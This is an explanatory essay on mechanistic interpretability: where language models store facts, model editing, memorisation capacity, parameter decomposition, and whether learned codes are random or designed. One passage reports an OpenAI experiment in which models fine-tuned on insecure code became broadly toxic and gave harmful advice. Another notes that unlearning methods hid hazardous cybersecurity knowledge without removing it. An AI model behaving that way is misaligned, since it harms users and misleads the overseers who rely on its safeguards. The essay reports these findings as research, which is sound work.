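The vector for "Needle" alone does little to suggest a tower, since the word usually means a sewing needle. In the early layers, attention brings information about "Space" to the position of "Needle", the last token of the landmark's name. MLP neurons at that position can then respond to the combination. They add vectors to the residual stream for things associated with the landmark, such as towers, Washington state and Seattle. Meanwhile, the position of the final "of" receives information from "city" that the answer should be a city. In the middle and upper layers,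 attention moves information about the landmark to that final position. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's output vector.

This outline comes largely from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions in two language models. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%.

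Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up the Facts* that a model often produces an answer by adding contributions that would each be too weak alone. Suppose a model is asked which city the Space Needle is in, and only "Seattle", "Paris" and "tower" compete. Components that respond to "Space Needle" add 2 to the scores of "Seattle" and "tower", and components that respond to "city" add 2 to "Seattle" and "Paris". "Seattle" ends up with 4 and the others with 2, which gives it a probability of 79%. With only one of the two contributions, it ties with one of the others at 47%. The right answer therefore also depends on the components that respond to "city", which store no information about the Space Needle.

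### MLP layers as key-value memories

Mor Geva and colleagues had earlier proposed an influential account of what the MLP neurons do, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Leaving out biases, an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + …

with one term per neuron. The key kᵢ consists of the neuron's incoming weights, and the value vᵢ of its outgoing weights. The better the input matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to the stream. Without the non-linear function f, this would be the recall formula of the linear associator.

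Geva's team tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and asked annotators to look for patterns. The annotators found at least one for every key, and 3.6 on average. The patterns in lower layers were mostly superficial, such as a shared last word, while those in upper layers more often concerned a topic.

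The researchers also converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the actual next token in the example that most strongly activated its key in up to 3.5% of cases. That is far above chance, but it means that very few neurons work like an entry in a reference book, with a question as the key and its answer as the value. In at least 68% of cases, the whole layer's top token differed from that of every active neuron, so the prediction came from the neurons' combined output.

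Keys and values remain useful for interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared them with learned dictionaries and found them nearly as easy to interpret. But a neuron can be interpretable without containing a whole fact.

### Causal tracing and editing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to locate individual facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run uses a normal prompt, such as one about the location of the Space Needle, which the model completes with "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. The third repeats the second but restores one activation vector from the first run, at one position and layer. If the probability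 of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information needed for the prediction.

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject. They could not isolate a single layer with this method because it restored MLP outputs in runs of about ten neighbouring layers.

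They then rewrote facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix W of one MLP layer as a linear associator. Here the key k is the layer's whole pattern of hidden activations at the subject's last token, so each fact involves many neurons, whereas in Geva's account every neuron is a memory of its own. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the program first finds an output v that makes the model answer "Rome", and then changes the matrix to

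W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (u·k), where u = C⁻¹k

The new matrix maps the key k exactly to v. For any other key, the output changes in proportion to that key's dot product with u. The matrix C records which directions are common among keys from ordinary text. Using its inverse shifts the change away from those directions to protect other facts.

In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one for every edited prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was the more likely one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edits. At the time, the success of these edits seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

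### Edits also work elsewhere

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best in the layer where tracing finds the strongest effect for that fact. They edited facts at many layers of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer.

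The tracing result and the success of an edit were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Some layers are better places to edit, whether or not tracing points to them for the fact in question. Other editing methods and other versions of the task gave similar results. The tracing result helped slightly when the edit had to make the model produce the right answer from a noisy prompt, which is nearly what tracing does, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

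This may be because later layers receive only a running total from the residual stream, so an edit can succeed without changing the weights that produced the old answer. If those weights add 2 to the score for "Paris", an edit in another layer can add 5 to the score for "Rome" without removing the 2. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can write the answer, but it doesn't show that the layer did so before the edit.

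"The fact is stored in this layer" could therefore mean that information about the fact passes through the layer, which tracing tests, or that changing the layer's weights can change the answer, which editing tests. A third, stronger claim is that removing those weights would remove the fact, however someone asks for it. The fourth and strongest is that the weights contain that fact and little else. Hase and colleagues' result shows only that we can't use the first claim to predict the second, so tracing may still be right about where the information passes. Neither test establishes the third or fourth claim, although people who want a model to forget something usually need at least the third.

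Shone and Dunlap examined published models trained with various "unlearning" methods to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. So a model may still have a fact in its weights even if it reliably fails to answer questions about it.

Developers can also choose in advance where a language model stores certain knowledge. A July 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* isolates knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses in particular modules that can then be switched on or off. In such a model, "stored in this module" has a clear meaning because the training procedure, unlike ordinary training, was designed to put the knowledge there.

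### Many neurons, related meanings

Shone and Dunlap had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and most of those neurons had meanings related to the fact. The researchers describe recall as running along several paths, each of which a person can interpret.

For the Space Needle, such neurons might represent Seattle, the Pacific Northwest, towers or world's fairs, and each would also serve many other facts. Switching off a neuron for Seattle could also weaken the model's answers about the city's football team, while the other neurons might still be enough to locate the Space Needle. This would be composition in Olah's sense, because the fact would be spread over reusable parts with their own meanings. An arbitrary code, like Thorpe's four-unit code for coloured shapes, would also need many neurons per fact, but nobody could guess from the neurons' meanings which fact they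 served.

"Related to the fact" is a loose standard, since neurons for Europe, iron and tourism would all count as related to the Eiffel Tower. The finding makes it less plausible that the codes for facts are arbitrary, but it doesn't provide a way to tell from the neurons that the tower is in Paris.

### How many bits a weight holds

Researchers can measure how much a network has memorised without knowing where the information is stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on biographies of invented people, with attributes such as birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A program drew these attributes at random, so the researchers knew exactly how much information they contained. A birth city chosen from 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits to specify. If the trained model gives the right city a probability of ½, 1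 bit of uncertainty remains, so its weights must account for the other 6.6. Adding this up over all people and attributes gives a lower bound on what the model has stored.

Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits of factual information per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. One person's attributes take about 48 bits, so at the higher rate a model with 100 million weights could store roughly four million biographies. Rounding the weights to eight bits each after training did not reduce this capacity.

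Allen-Zhu and Li also trained transformers without MLP layers. With 1,000 exposures per fact, these models also stored about 2 bits per weight, so attention weights can store facts when a model has no MLP layers. With 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers reduced capacity. The tracing results therefore describe where facts end up in models that have both kinds of layer, but the architecture does not require facts to be stored there.

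Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured a higher capacity in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained models on sequences of random tokens, which contain nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. They calculated how many fewer bits it takes to write down the data with the model's help than without it. As they added more data, this saving stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training with 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8.

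| Study | Data | Training | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 100 exposures per fact | About 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 exposures per fact | About 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | Until the total stopped growing | About 3.6 |

Training length probably explains part of the difference, since going from 100 to 1,000 exposures already doubled the first figure. The scoring also differs. Morris and colleagues count every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only the names and attributes, although the model also has to learn the sentences around them. With biographies, the model must also connect each attribute to a name that may come much earlier in the text. It is unclear how much each of these factors contributes.

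At either figure, giving each fact its own neuron would be very inefficient. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, with 4,096 for each of its two weighted sums and 4,096 for its output. At 2 bits per weight, it could store about 3,200 facts of the "which of 200 cities" type. A model might not use all of this capacity, and no evidence shows that Llama does. But a network with more facts to learn than neurons has to use the same neurons for multiple facts, and the capacity measurements show that training can find very efficient ways to do this.

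### Splitting the weights into parts

If many facts share the same neurons, the natural units of storage may be patterns of weights that span neurons and layers. Parameter decomposition looks for such patterns. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of the fact that the sky is blue. A network might implement this fact with many neurons in several layers, but they argue that a single vector in parameter space (a list with one number for every weight in the network) would still implement it. Subtracting that vector should affect the network's output for inputs that require the fact and leave its other outputs unchanged.

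One method splits all of a network's weights into a sum of vectors. It trains the vectors so that they add up to the original weights, each one is simple, and as few as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.

The last requirement matters because the weights alone don't determine the parts. In the linear associator, two different pairs of associations produced the same eight weights. One decomposition reads the directions (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½), and the other reads (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). If the network receives only the first two directions as inputs, the first decomposition needs one part for each input and the second needs both of its parts, so the method selects the first. If the inputs were (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), it would select the second.

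Braun and colleagues recovered the intended parts, with small errors, in three toy networks. One was the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. Its apparent advantage later turned out to depend on a mixing term, so its true parts are less certain than they seemed. The method was also computationally demanding, because every part was as large as the whole network.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey found a cheaper way in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which splits each weight matrix into outer products. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which develops the approach further, describes what such a part does to an input *x*:

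contribution = g · (v·x) · u

The part reads the direction *v* and writes the direction *u*. The number *g* comes from a separately trained function that estimates whether the part matters for this input.

### Results on a small language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied the method to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They split 24 weight matrices into parts, leaving out those that convert between tokens and vectors. Of the 38,912 parts they allowed for, 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text.

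A part counts as unimportant only if removing it, alone or with any combination of the other unimportant parts, doesn't change the output. Removing them all at once is too weak a test because their effects can cancel out. If one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one changes the score by 3, so both matter. Since nobody can try every combination, the training program tries random ones and searches for the most damaging ones.

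The parts reproduced the model's behaviour only approximately.

| What remained of the model | Loss | Share of the original training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Important parts only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 20% lower. Deliberately harmful combinations did far more damage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictions moved from the original model's, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination. After 160 steps it was 25, and the predictions had little to do with the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but they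 describe theirs as clearly not robust to a search that long.

They also compared their parts with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate MLP layers. The parts gave better predictions for the same number of active elements when each method used its usual training objective. With matching objectives, the parts no longer had that advantage, although they did better on tests they had not been trained for. Many parts in the attention layers spanned several attention heads, the units into which designers divide those layers, but the researchers could still describe what these parts did. Some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along the direction they read or against it, much like the two poles of Cammarata's neurons.

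As a proof of concept, the researchers edited some of the parts by hand and changed how the model predicts words for emotions. This is a different kind of evidence from a ROME edit, because the researchers worked out the change from their understanding of what the parts do, while ROME searches for whatever change produces the desired answer. Their detailed case studies concern grammar and punctuation, such as choosing between "his" and "her" and closing brackets. The single vector for "the sky is blue" is still a hypothesis, and a model of this size has learned few facts on which to test it.

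## What it means for a code to be stochastic or designed

Asking whether a code is "stochastic or deterministically designed" combines two independent questions: whether chance influenced which pattern stands for which thing, and whether anyone specified the code. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, had to infer what each part of their small model does, because nobody specified it during training. People often call such codes random, in contrast to designed ones.

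### Four kinds of code

| | Without chance | With chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone specified the code** | One-hot inputs | Random vectors in hyperdimensional computing |
| **Learning from data produced the code** | Principal components | Ordinary training |

A one-hot code gives each item in a list its own unit. With the list "cat, dog, fox", a programmer might represent "dog" as (0, 1, 0). Rumelhart and colleagues used one-hot inputs for the 24 people in their family trees. A one-hot code involves no chance, and anyone who has the list can read it.

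Hyperdimensional computing represents symbols as very long vectors called hypervectors. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) places it between neural networks and older AI programs that manipulated symbols. The designer usually lists the basic concepts of a problem and assigns each a random hypervector, as *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (2021) describes. This works because long random vectors, like the random cues of a linear associator, are nearly orthogonal. According to *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020), the angle between two random vectors with 10,000 coordinates is almost certain to be within 5 degrees of a right angle.

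Such a code can even solve the binding problem, which defeated Thorpe's eight-unit code. Suppose "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" each have a random vector of 10,000 values, all +1 or −1. To represent a red circle together with a blue square, the program multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate within each object and adds the results:

h = red × circle + blue × square

To find the circle's colour, it multiplies h by "circle". Since every coordinate of "circle" times itself is 1, this gives

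h × circle = red + (blue × square × circle)

The part in brackets looks like a new random vector, so the dot product of the result with "red" is about 10,000. Its dot product with any other colour is usually within a few hundred of zero. If the scene had contained a blue circle and a red square, the same calculation would have given "blue".

A random-number generator set every coordinate of these vectors, and no single coordinate means anything. The code is still fully designed, because the program stores a table of which vector stands for which symbol. So a designed code can be distributed, random and unreadable unit by unit.

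In principal component analysis, the data determine the code. The four points (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) vary most along the direction (1, 1), which accounts for 90% of their variance. A code that keeps only each point's position along this direction gives both (2, 1) and (1, 2) the value 2.12 and reconstructs both as (1.5, 1.5). Nobody specified the direction, and the calculation uses no random numbers. Only the sign is arbitrary, since (−1, −1) describes the same line.

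A neural network can learn this code. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) restates the known result that, for any data, the best linear autoencoder with one hidden unit uses the leading principal direction. With more hidden units, the data no longer determine the whole code. According to *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019), such networks learn the space spanned by the top principal directions, but not the directions themselves. If two hidden units could hold the values *a* and *b*, they could also hold *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* with the same loss, because the decoder can undo the change. The starting weights can therefore determine which version the network learns.

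Ordinary training is the fourth case because it starts from random weights and shuffles the data. But learning doesn't require chance, even in a non-linear network. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, Shkolnikov (2026) trained a network with 1.83 million weights to classify heart rhythms without using any random seed. The starting weights came from formulas, such as those for cosine waves. For a unit with four inputs, one wave gives 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, and the next gives 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 and 0.71, before rescaling. A fixed rule based on the golden ratio set the order of the data, and the program avoided operations whose results can vary between runs. On the same hardware, independent runs produced identical trained weights.

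Rumelhart and colleagues found that hidden units have to start out different from one another, but Shkolnikov's result shows that the differences don't have to be random. Nothing in his network was random, yet nobody specified what any hidden unit should respond to.

### Five things called random

"Random" can refer to at least five things about a neural network, which act at different times.

| Source | When it acts | What it can change |
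|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Before training | The code the network learns |
| Data order | During training | The code the network learns |
| Rounding in a varying order | During training and use | The trained weights, or the last digits of an activation |
| Random units | Whenever the network processes an input | The pattern for that input |
| Sampling of output words | After the network has scored the possible words | The text |

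Training can involve other random choices. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list random changes to the training examples, such as flipping images, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Programs normally turn dropout off after training.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can make the result of an addition depend on its order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 back to 1,230, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,230 and rounds 1,238 to 1,240. The same order always gives the same result, so the result varies by chance only if something unpredictable determines the order, such as which of several processor cores finishes first. In one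 test by Summers and Dinneen, this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. Setting a seed doesn't prevent this variation. Programmers can turn it off, but doing so reduced the speed of the software library that Summers and Dinneen tested by about 15%.

Random units make the code itself stochastic. In a Boltzmann machine, a type of network from the 1980s, a unit's total input determines only the probability that it turns on. With a total input of 2, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, so the same input to the network can produce different patterns on different occasions. A variational autoencoder computes a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of its code, then draws a random value from the normal distribution they define. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, about 95% of the values lie between 1 and 3. The weights still determine the probabilities,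 so these networks assign each input a fixed distribution over patterns.

Trained language models normally have no random units. Randomness is introduced only after the model has computed its scores, when a program uses them to draw a token. So a chatbot that gives two different answers to the same question may have represented the question identically both times.

### The same input usually gets the same pattern

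A trained network without random units produces the same activations for the same input every time, apart from small rounding differences. For a transformer, the input is all the text the model can use at that point. The vector for "bank" differs between a text about rivers and one about loans because the texts differ, not because of chance.

People who use language models through a server often see different answers to the same prompt, even when the program always picks the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to the way servers batch requests. On a graphics processor, the same large matrix multiplication gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row, and the other operations a language model needs to process text are normally just as repeatable. But a server handles many users' requests together in a batch.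 The size of the batch depends on how many other people are sending requests, which a user can't control, and it affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, and therefore the rounding.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open language model, by running one prompt alone and in four different batches, always taking the highest-scoring token. Three of the batches gave the same text as the prompt alone. The fourth, which contained eight copies of the prompt, gave different text starting at the 58th token. A tiny rounding difference can have this effect when two tokens have almost equal scores, because it can change which one is picked, and the model then continues from that token.

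*Vosti* (2026) proposes a strict standard for determinism that separates the model's scores from the choice of words. A system meets it if every run with the same model, settings, prompt and sampler state produces scores that match to the last bit. Two widely used server programs failed this standard even in modes meant to remove the effect of batches. Still, exact repeatability seems achievable through engineering. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs by fixing the order of the additions. This added an overhead of about 61.5%, which another team later cut to about 34%.

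These differences matter to anyone who wants to reproduce a text exactly, but they have little bearing on the code, because changes in the last digits of an activation don't alter which direction represents "French".

### What a fixed seed does

A random-number generator is a deterministic program, so reusing a seed repeats every random choice it controls. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), fixing the seeds for the starting weights, the order of the images and the random changes to them produced the same network every time.

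The same seed doesn't automatically reproduce a training run on a different machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor and an Apple one produce three different random sequences from the same seed, and also round differently. Donaghy and colleagues were training a language model with 1.61 billion weights, so they calculated each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, and fixed the order of every addition. Anyone can replay any training step on a single supported machine and compare the result bit for bit. Larger developers also want repeatable training, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic operations as helpful for finding faults.

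Training OPEN-1B with a fixed seed reproduces the same random outcomes, but it doesn't make the code designed, because nobody chose the patterns. The seed is only a number, and the training program contains no table that matches patterns with things. Someone could repeat the training exactly and still not know which direction stands for "French".

Shkolnikov also points out that fixing a seed makes the randomness reproducible but leaves the result dependent on the seed. His method uses no seed, but the result still depends on where training starts. He compared four families of starting patterns, and their average scores were nearly equal, from 0.955 to 0.959 out of 1. His choice of cosine waves was therefore somewhat arbitrary too, and networks with equal scores may have learned different codes.

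### "Grown, not built"

Many researchers and writers compare neural networks to living things to convey the lack of a designer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits Chris Olah with the remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei explains that people set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the model's mechanisms emerge from these. He compares this to choosing a plant's species and giving it water, sunlight and a trellis, which roughly determine where it grows but not its exact shape.

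Geoffrey Hinton made the same distinction in an interview with CBS News. When the interviewer objected that people had designed these systems, Hinton replied that they had designed only the learning algorithm, which was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". The algorithm produces the networks by interacting with data.

The phrase has several variants. Astral Codex Ten has "grown, not built", and TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* contrasts "grown" with "coded by hand". In *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, Jeffrey reports that Josh Batson of Anthropic uses a similar phrase. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, called a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted" (*Resources for Chapter 2*). Lawfare's account of the book lists the fact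 that AI is grown rather than crafted among the main sources of the danger they see.

Most of these writers mean both that nobody specified the mechanisms inside a network and that nobody understands them in detail. These are often both true, but either can be true without the other. Nobody specified the direction (1, 1) for the four data points above, yet anyone can work out why the calculation produces it. Programmers can also write every line of a large program and still not understand how all of it behaves.

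"Grown" does not mean random either. Cammarata uses the idea of growth to argue that neurons are easier to understand once we know how they developed. The newsletter Hyperdimensional illustrates this with a hypothetical neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, all of which are products of Italy. A neuron's history can explain its responses only if the neuron developed in a somewhat regular way.

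According to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Eric Ho of Goodfire, the company that employs Cammarata, hopes that interpretability will let people "intentionally design" networks instead of growing them. A researcher who deciphers a trained network's code would still have to change the network, or how people train it, to help design that code.

### The argument that learned codes are undesigned

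The reasoning behind the phrase can be set out in steps:

1. People choose a network's architecture, training data and objective.
2. None of these states which pattern of activation stands for which thing.
3. The optimiser determines the patterns by adjusting the weights to reduce the loss.
4. A code is designed only if someone stated which pattern stands for which thing.
5. So the codes that networks learn in this way are not designed.

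Premise 3 overstates the optimiser's role. In the linear autoencoder with one hidden unit, the data and objective determine the direction, so any optimiser that finds the minimum reaches the same code. With more units, the code also depends on the starting weights. This correction doesn't support the idea of a designer, because neither the data nor random starting weights specify what the patterns mean.

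Premise 2 is false for a language model's input and output. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, uses a table that gives each token a number, such as 500 for "dog". A common way to build the table is to start with single characters and repeatedly merge the pair that most often occurs side by side. The list of tokens therefore comes from data, but the numbering is an explicit code, fixed before the model's training begins. The model's output uses the same table, so the 500th score is assigned to "dog" in advance. Between input and output, training determines the vector for "dog" and everything the later layers do with it.

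Position encodings are a more interesting exception because they affect the inside of the network. Attention by itself has no information about the order of the tokens, so designers have to supply it. The original transformer added fixed sine and cosine waves to the token vectors, which is a designed, distributed code for position. OPEN-1B and many other recent models use rotary encodings. When an attention component compares two tokens, it first rotates pairs of coordinates in each token's vector by an angle proportional to the token's position *m*. For pair *k* of a vector with *d* coordinates, the angle is

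m · θ^(−2k/d)

with *k* counted from 0. Donaghy and colleagues set θ to 500,000, the value used in Llama 3. The first pair turns by one radian per token, while the last turns so slowly that a full circle takes more than a million tokens. Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so the comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where they stand in the text. People specified all of this. They did not specify what the model should use it for, such as finding the previous word or the subject of a verb.

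Developers can also choose where a network represents something without choosing the code itself. The July 2026 study confined certain knowledge to particular modules, but training still determined the patterns inside them.

When a company fine-tunes a model towards a specified character, it designs the character but not the internal code that produces it. The company may write a long description of how the model should behave, then train the model until it behaves that way. But the training signal is based on the model's answers, and many different internal patterns could produce an honest or polite answer.

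In an OpenAI experiment that Jeffrey describes, researchers trained models on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code. The models became toxic or sarcastic more generally, and some gave openly harmful advice. Training had also increased internal activity associated with several kinds of bad behaviour, not just the kind in the training examples. The experiment shows that choosing what a model should do does not determine how training changes its representations, although the researchers were not trying to create a specified character.

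A developer could go further and write an objective that refers to particular patterns. For example, the objective could reward one chosen unit for being active whenever the text is French. That unit's meaning would then be designed, even though gradient descent set the weights. Penalising a pattern rules out one code but doesn't specify its replacement. Astral Codex Ten explains that a model penalised during training for representing "cat" along a known direction may come to represent it along another if the concept is still useful for the task.

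Hinton's comparison with evolution suggests a different objection to premise 4. Natural selection can produce things that look designed, such as wings, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it really is a process of design, but without a designer. By the same reasoning, a loss function selects weights for how well they work. The 1 : 2 : 4 ratio in the network that detects symmetry is there because it helps the network do so, so it seems odd to call it undesigned.

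If "designed" means shaped to serve a function, many learned codes are designed. But a loss can only distinguish between codes that differ in their loss. In the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, the output depends only on the dot products between feature directions. Rotating all the directions together preserves these dot products, so it doesn't change the loss. An experimenter who knows the theory can set the sparsity so that five features will form a pentagon, and in that sense has designed the pentagon. But neither the experimenter's choice of sparsity nor the loss determines which way the pentagon points, and therefore which activations represent the first feature.

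## How much of a trained network's code is decided by chance

In the toy autoencoder, the starting weights determine which way the pentagon points. Almost every network has many codes that would work equally well. Some differ only in the order of the units, and others in which features the network uses.

### Reordering a layer

Swapping the two hidden units of the exclusive-or network, together with their weights, leaves every output the same. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning* that the units in any hidden layer can be reordered without changing the outputs, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, and a network with two such layers has about 13 trillion. Training programs normally draw the starting weights of all the units in a layer from the same distribution, so every ordering is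 equally likely, and it is a matter of chance whether unit 3 or unit 7 ends up doing a particular job.

The order of the hidden units doesn't affect what a network computes, but it matters when combining two networks. If the weights of the exclusive-or network are averaged with those of a copy whose hidden units are swapped, both hidden biases become −½, and so do both output weights, since −½ is the average of 1 and −2. The averaged network outputs 0 for every input, although both original networks gave the correct output for every input. For the same reason, weight edits that work in one network can fail in another.

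### Why a layer's axes are special

A layer without a non-linear function has even more equivalent codes, because a designer can rotate its activations by any angle and rotate the next layer's weights to match. The residual stream of a transformer is roughly like this. None of its coordinates has a special role, so there is little reason to expect a feature to lie along one.

The ReLU changes this because it acts on each unit separately. It turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotated layer computes something different. Reordering the units still preserves the network's output, as does doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights, but most rotations do not.

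Researchers call the neurons' axes a privileged basis when the architecture singles them out in this way. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that a network with a privileged basis can still represent a feature as a combination of neurons. The non-linear function only biases training toward the axes.

### Two features on one neuron by accident

In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features shared dimensions because there were more features than dimensions. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that features can share a neuron even when the network has more than enough neurons to represent them separately. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

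Their model is a similar autoencoder with an added penalty on the total size of the hidden activations, and each input has exactly one active feature. While the network is still learning a feature, gradient descent increases each of the feature's weights in proportion to its size, but the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Suppose the increase is 10% per unit of time and the reduction is 0.03. A weight of 0.5 then grows by 0.02, while a weight of 0.2 shrinks by 0.01. The gap widens until only one weight is left, usually the one that happened to start largest.

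With *m* neurons, two features have the same strongest neuron at the start with probability 1/*m*. If both weights have the same sign, each feature interferes with the other's output, and the interference drives one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and both features stay. With *n* features, the expected number of shared pairs is therefore about

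n(n − 1)/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 pairs with 256 neurons and four with 4,096 neurons, and experiments over this range agreed with it. Bringing the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 neurons, so widening the layer is an inefficient way to prevent these accidents. The pairs are also arbitrary, unlike the related meanings that Cammarata attributes to recursive generalization, so a new seed should produce different ones.

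The result depends on the features never occurring together. When two features on the same neuron are active together often enough, training can lower the loss by separating them, so the formula probably overstates the effect for such features.

### What the data decide

Strong patterns in the data leave less to chance. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out how this affects the order of learning in networks that have hidden layers but no non-linear functions. Such a network learns the correlations between its inputs and outputs as separate components. With one hidden layer and small starting weights, the learned strength *a* of a component grows according to

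da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

where *s* is the component's strength in the data and τ sets the speed of training. Growth is slow while *a* is near zero, then speeds up, and levels off at *s*. Suppose one component has strength 3, another has strength 1, and both start at 0.001. The first reaches half its final strength after 1.33τ and the second after 3.45τ. The weaker component would have to start about 65 times as strong to get there first, so the data almost always determine the order.

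The data also influence how related features are arranged. In the autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained on passages from Wikipedia, the directions for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. The word "January" appears with "February" and "December" more often than with "August", and the principal components of the raw word data show the same circle. "Christmas" and "summer" lie near the months they tend to appear with. If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

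The number of dimensions available affects how closely a network's code follows correlations in the data. In a smaller test with twelve features correlated in a cycle, a ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a matching circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, favours arrangements that follow the correlations because they need smaller weights.

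A task can produce an orderly arrangement even when the data have no such correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one US city to another, such as north-west from Denver to Seattle. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated. A linear probe fitted to some cities still predicted the map positions of others with an R² of 0.98, because the network had learned something close to their coordinates.

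The data and the task determine only part of these arrangements. "January" has to be next to "February", but the circle of months can lie in any plane of the hidden space and run in either direction.

### Matching the units of two image classifiers

Researchers can measure the role of chance by retraining the same network with a new random seed. Li and colleagues did this with four copies of an image classifier based on AlexNet. All four were almost equally accurate, with a correct first guess on 58.65% to 58.84% of test images.

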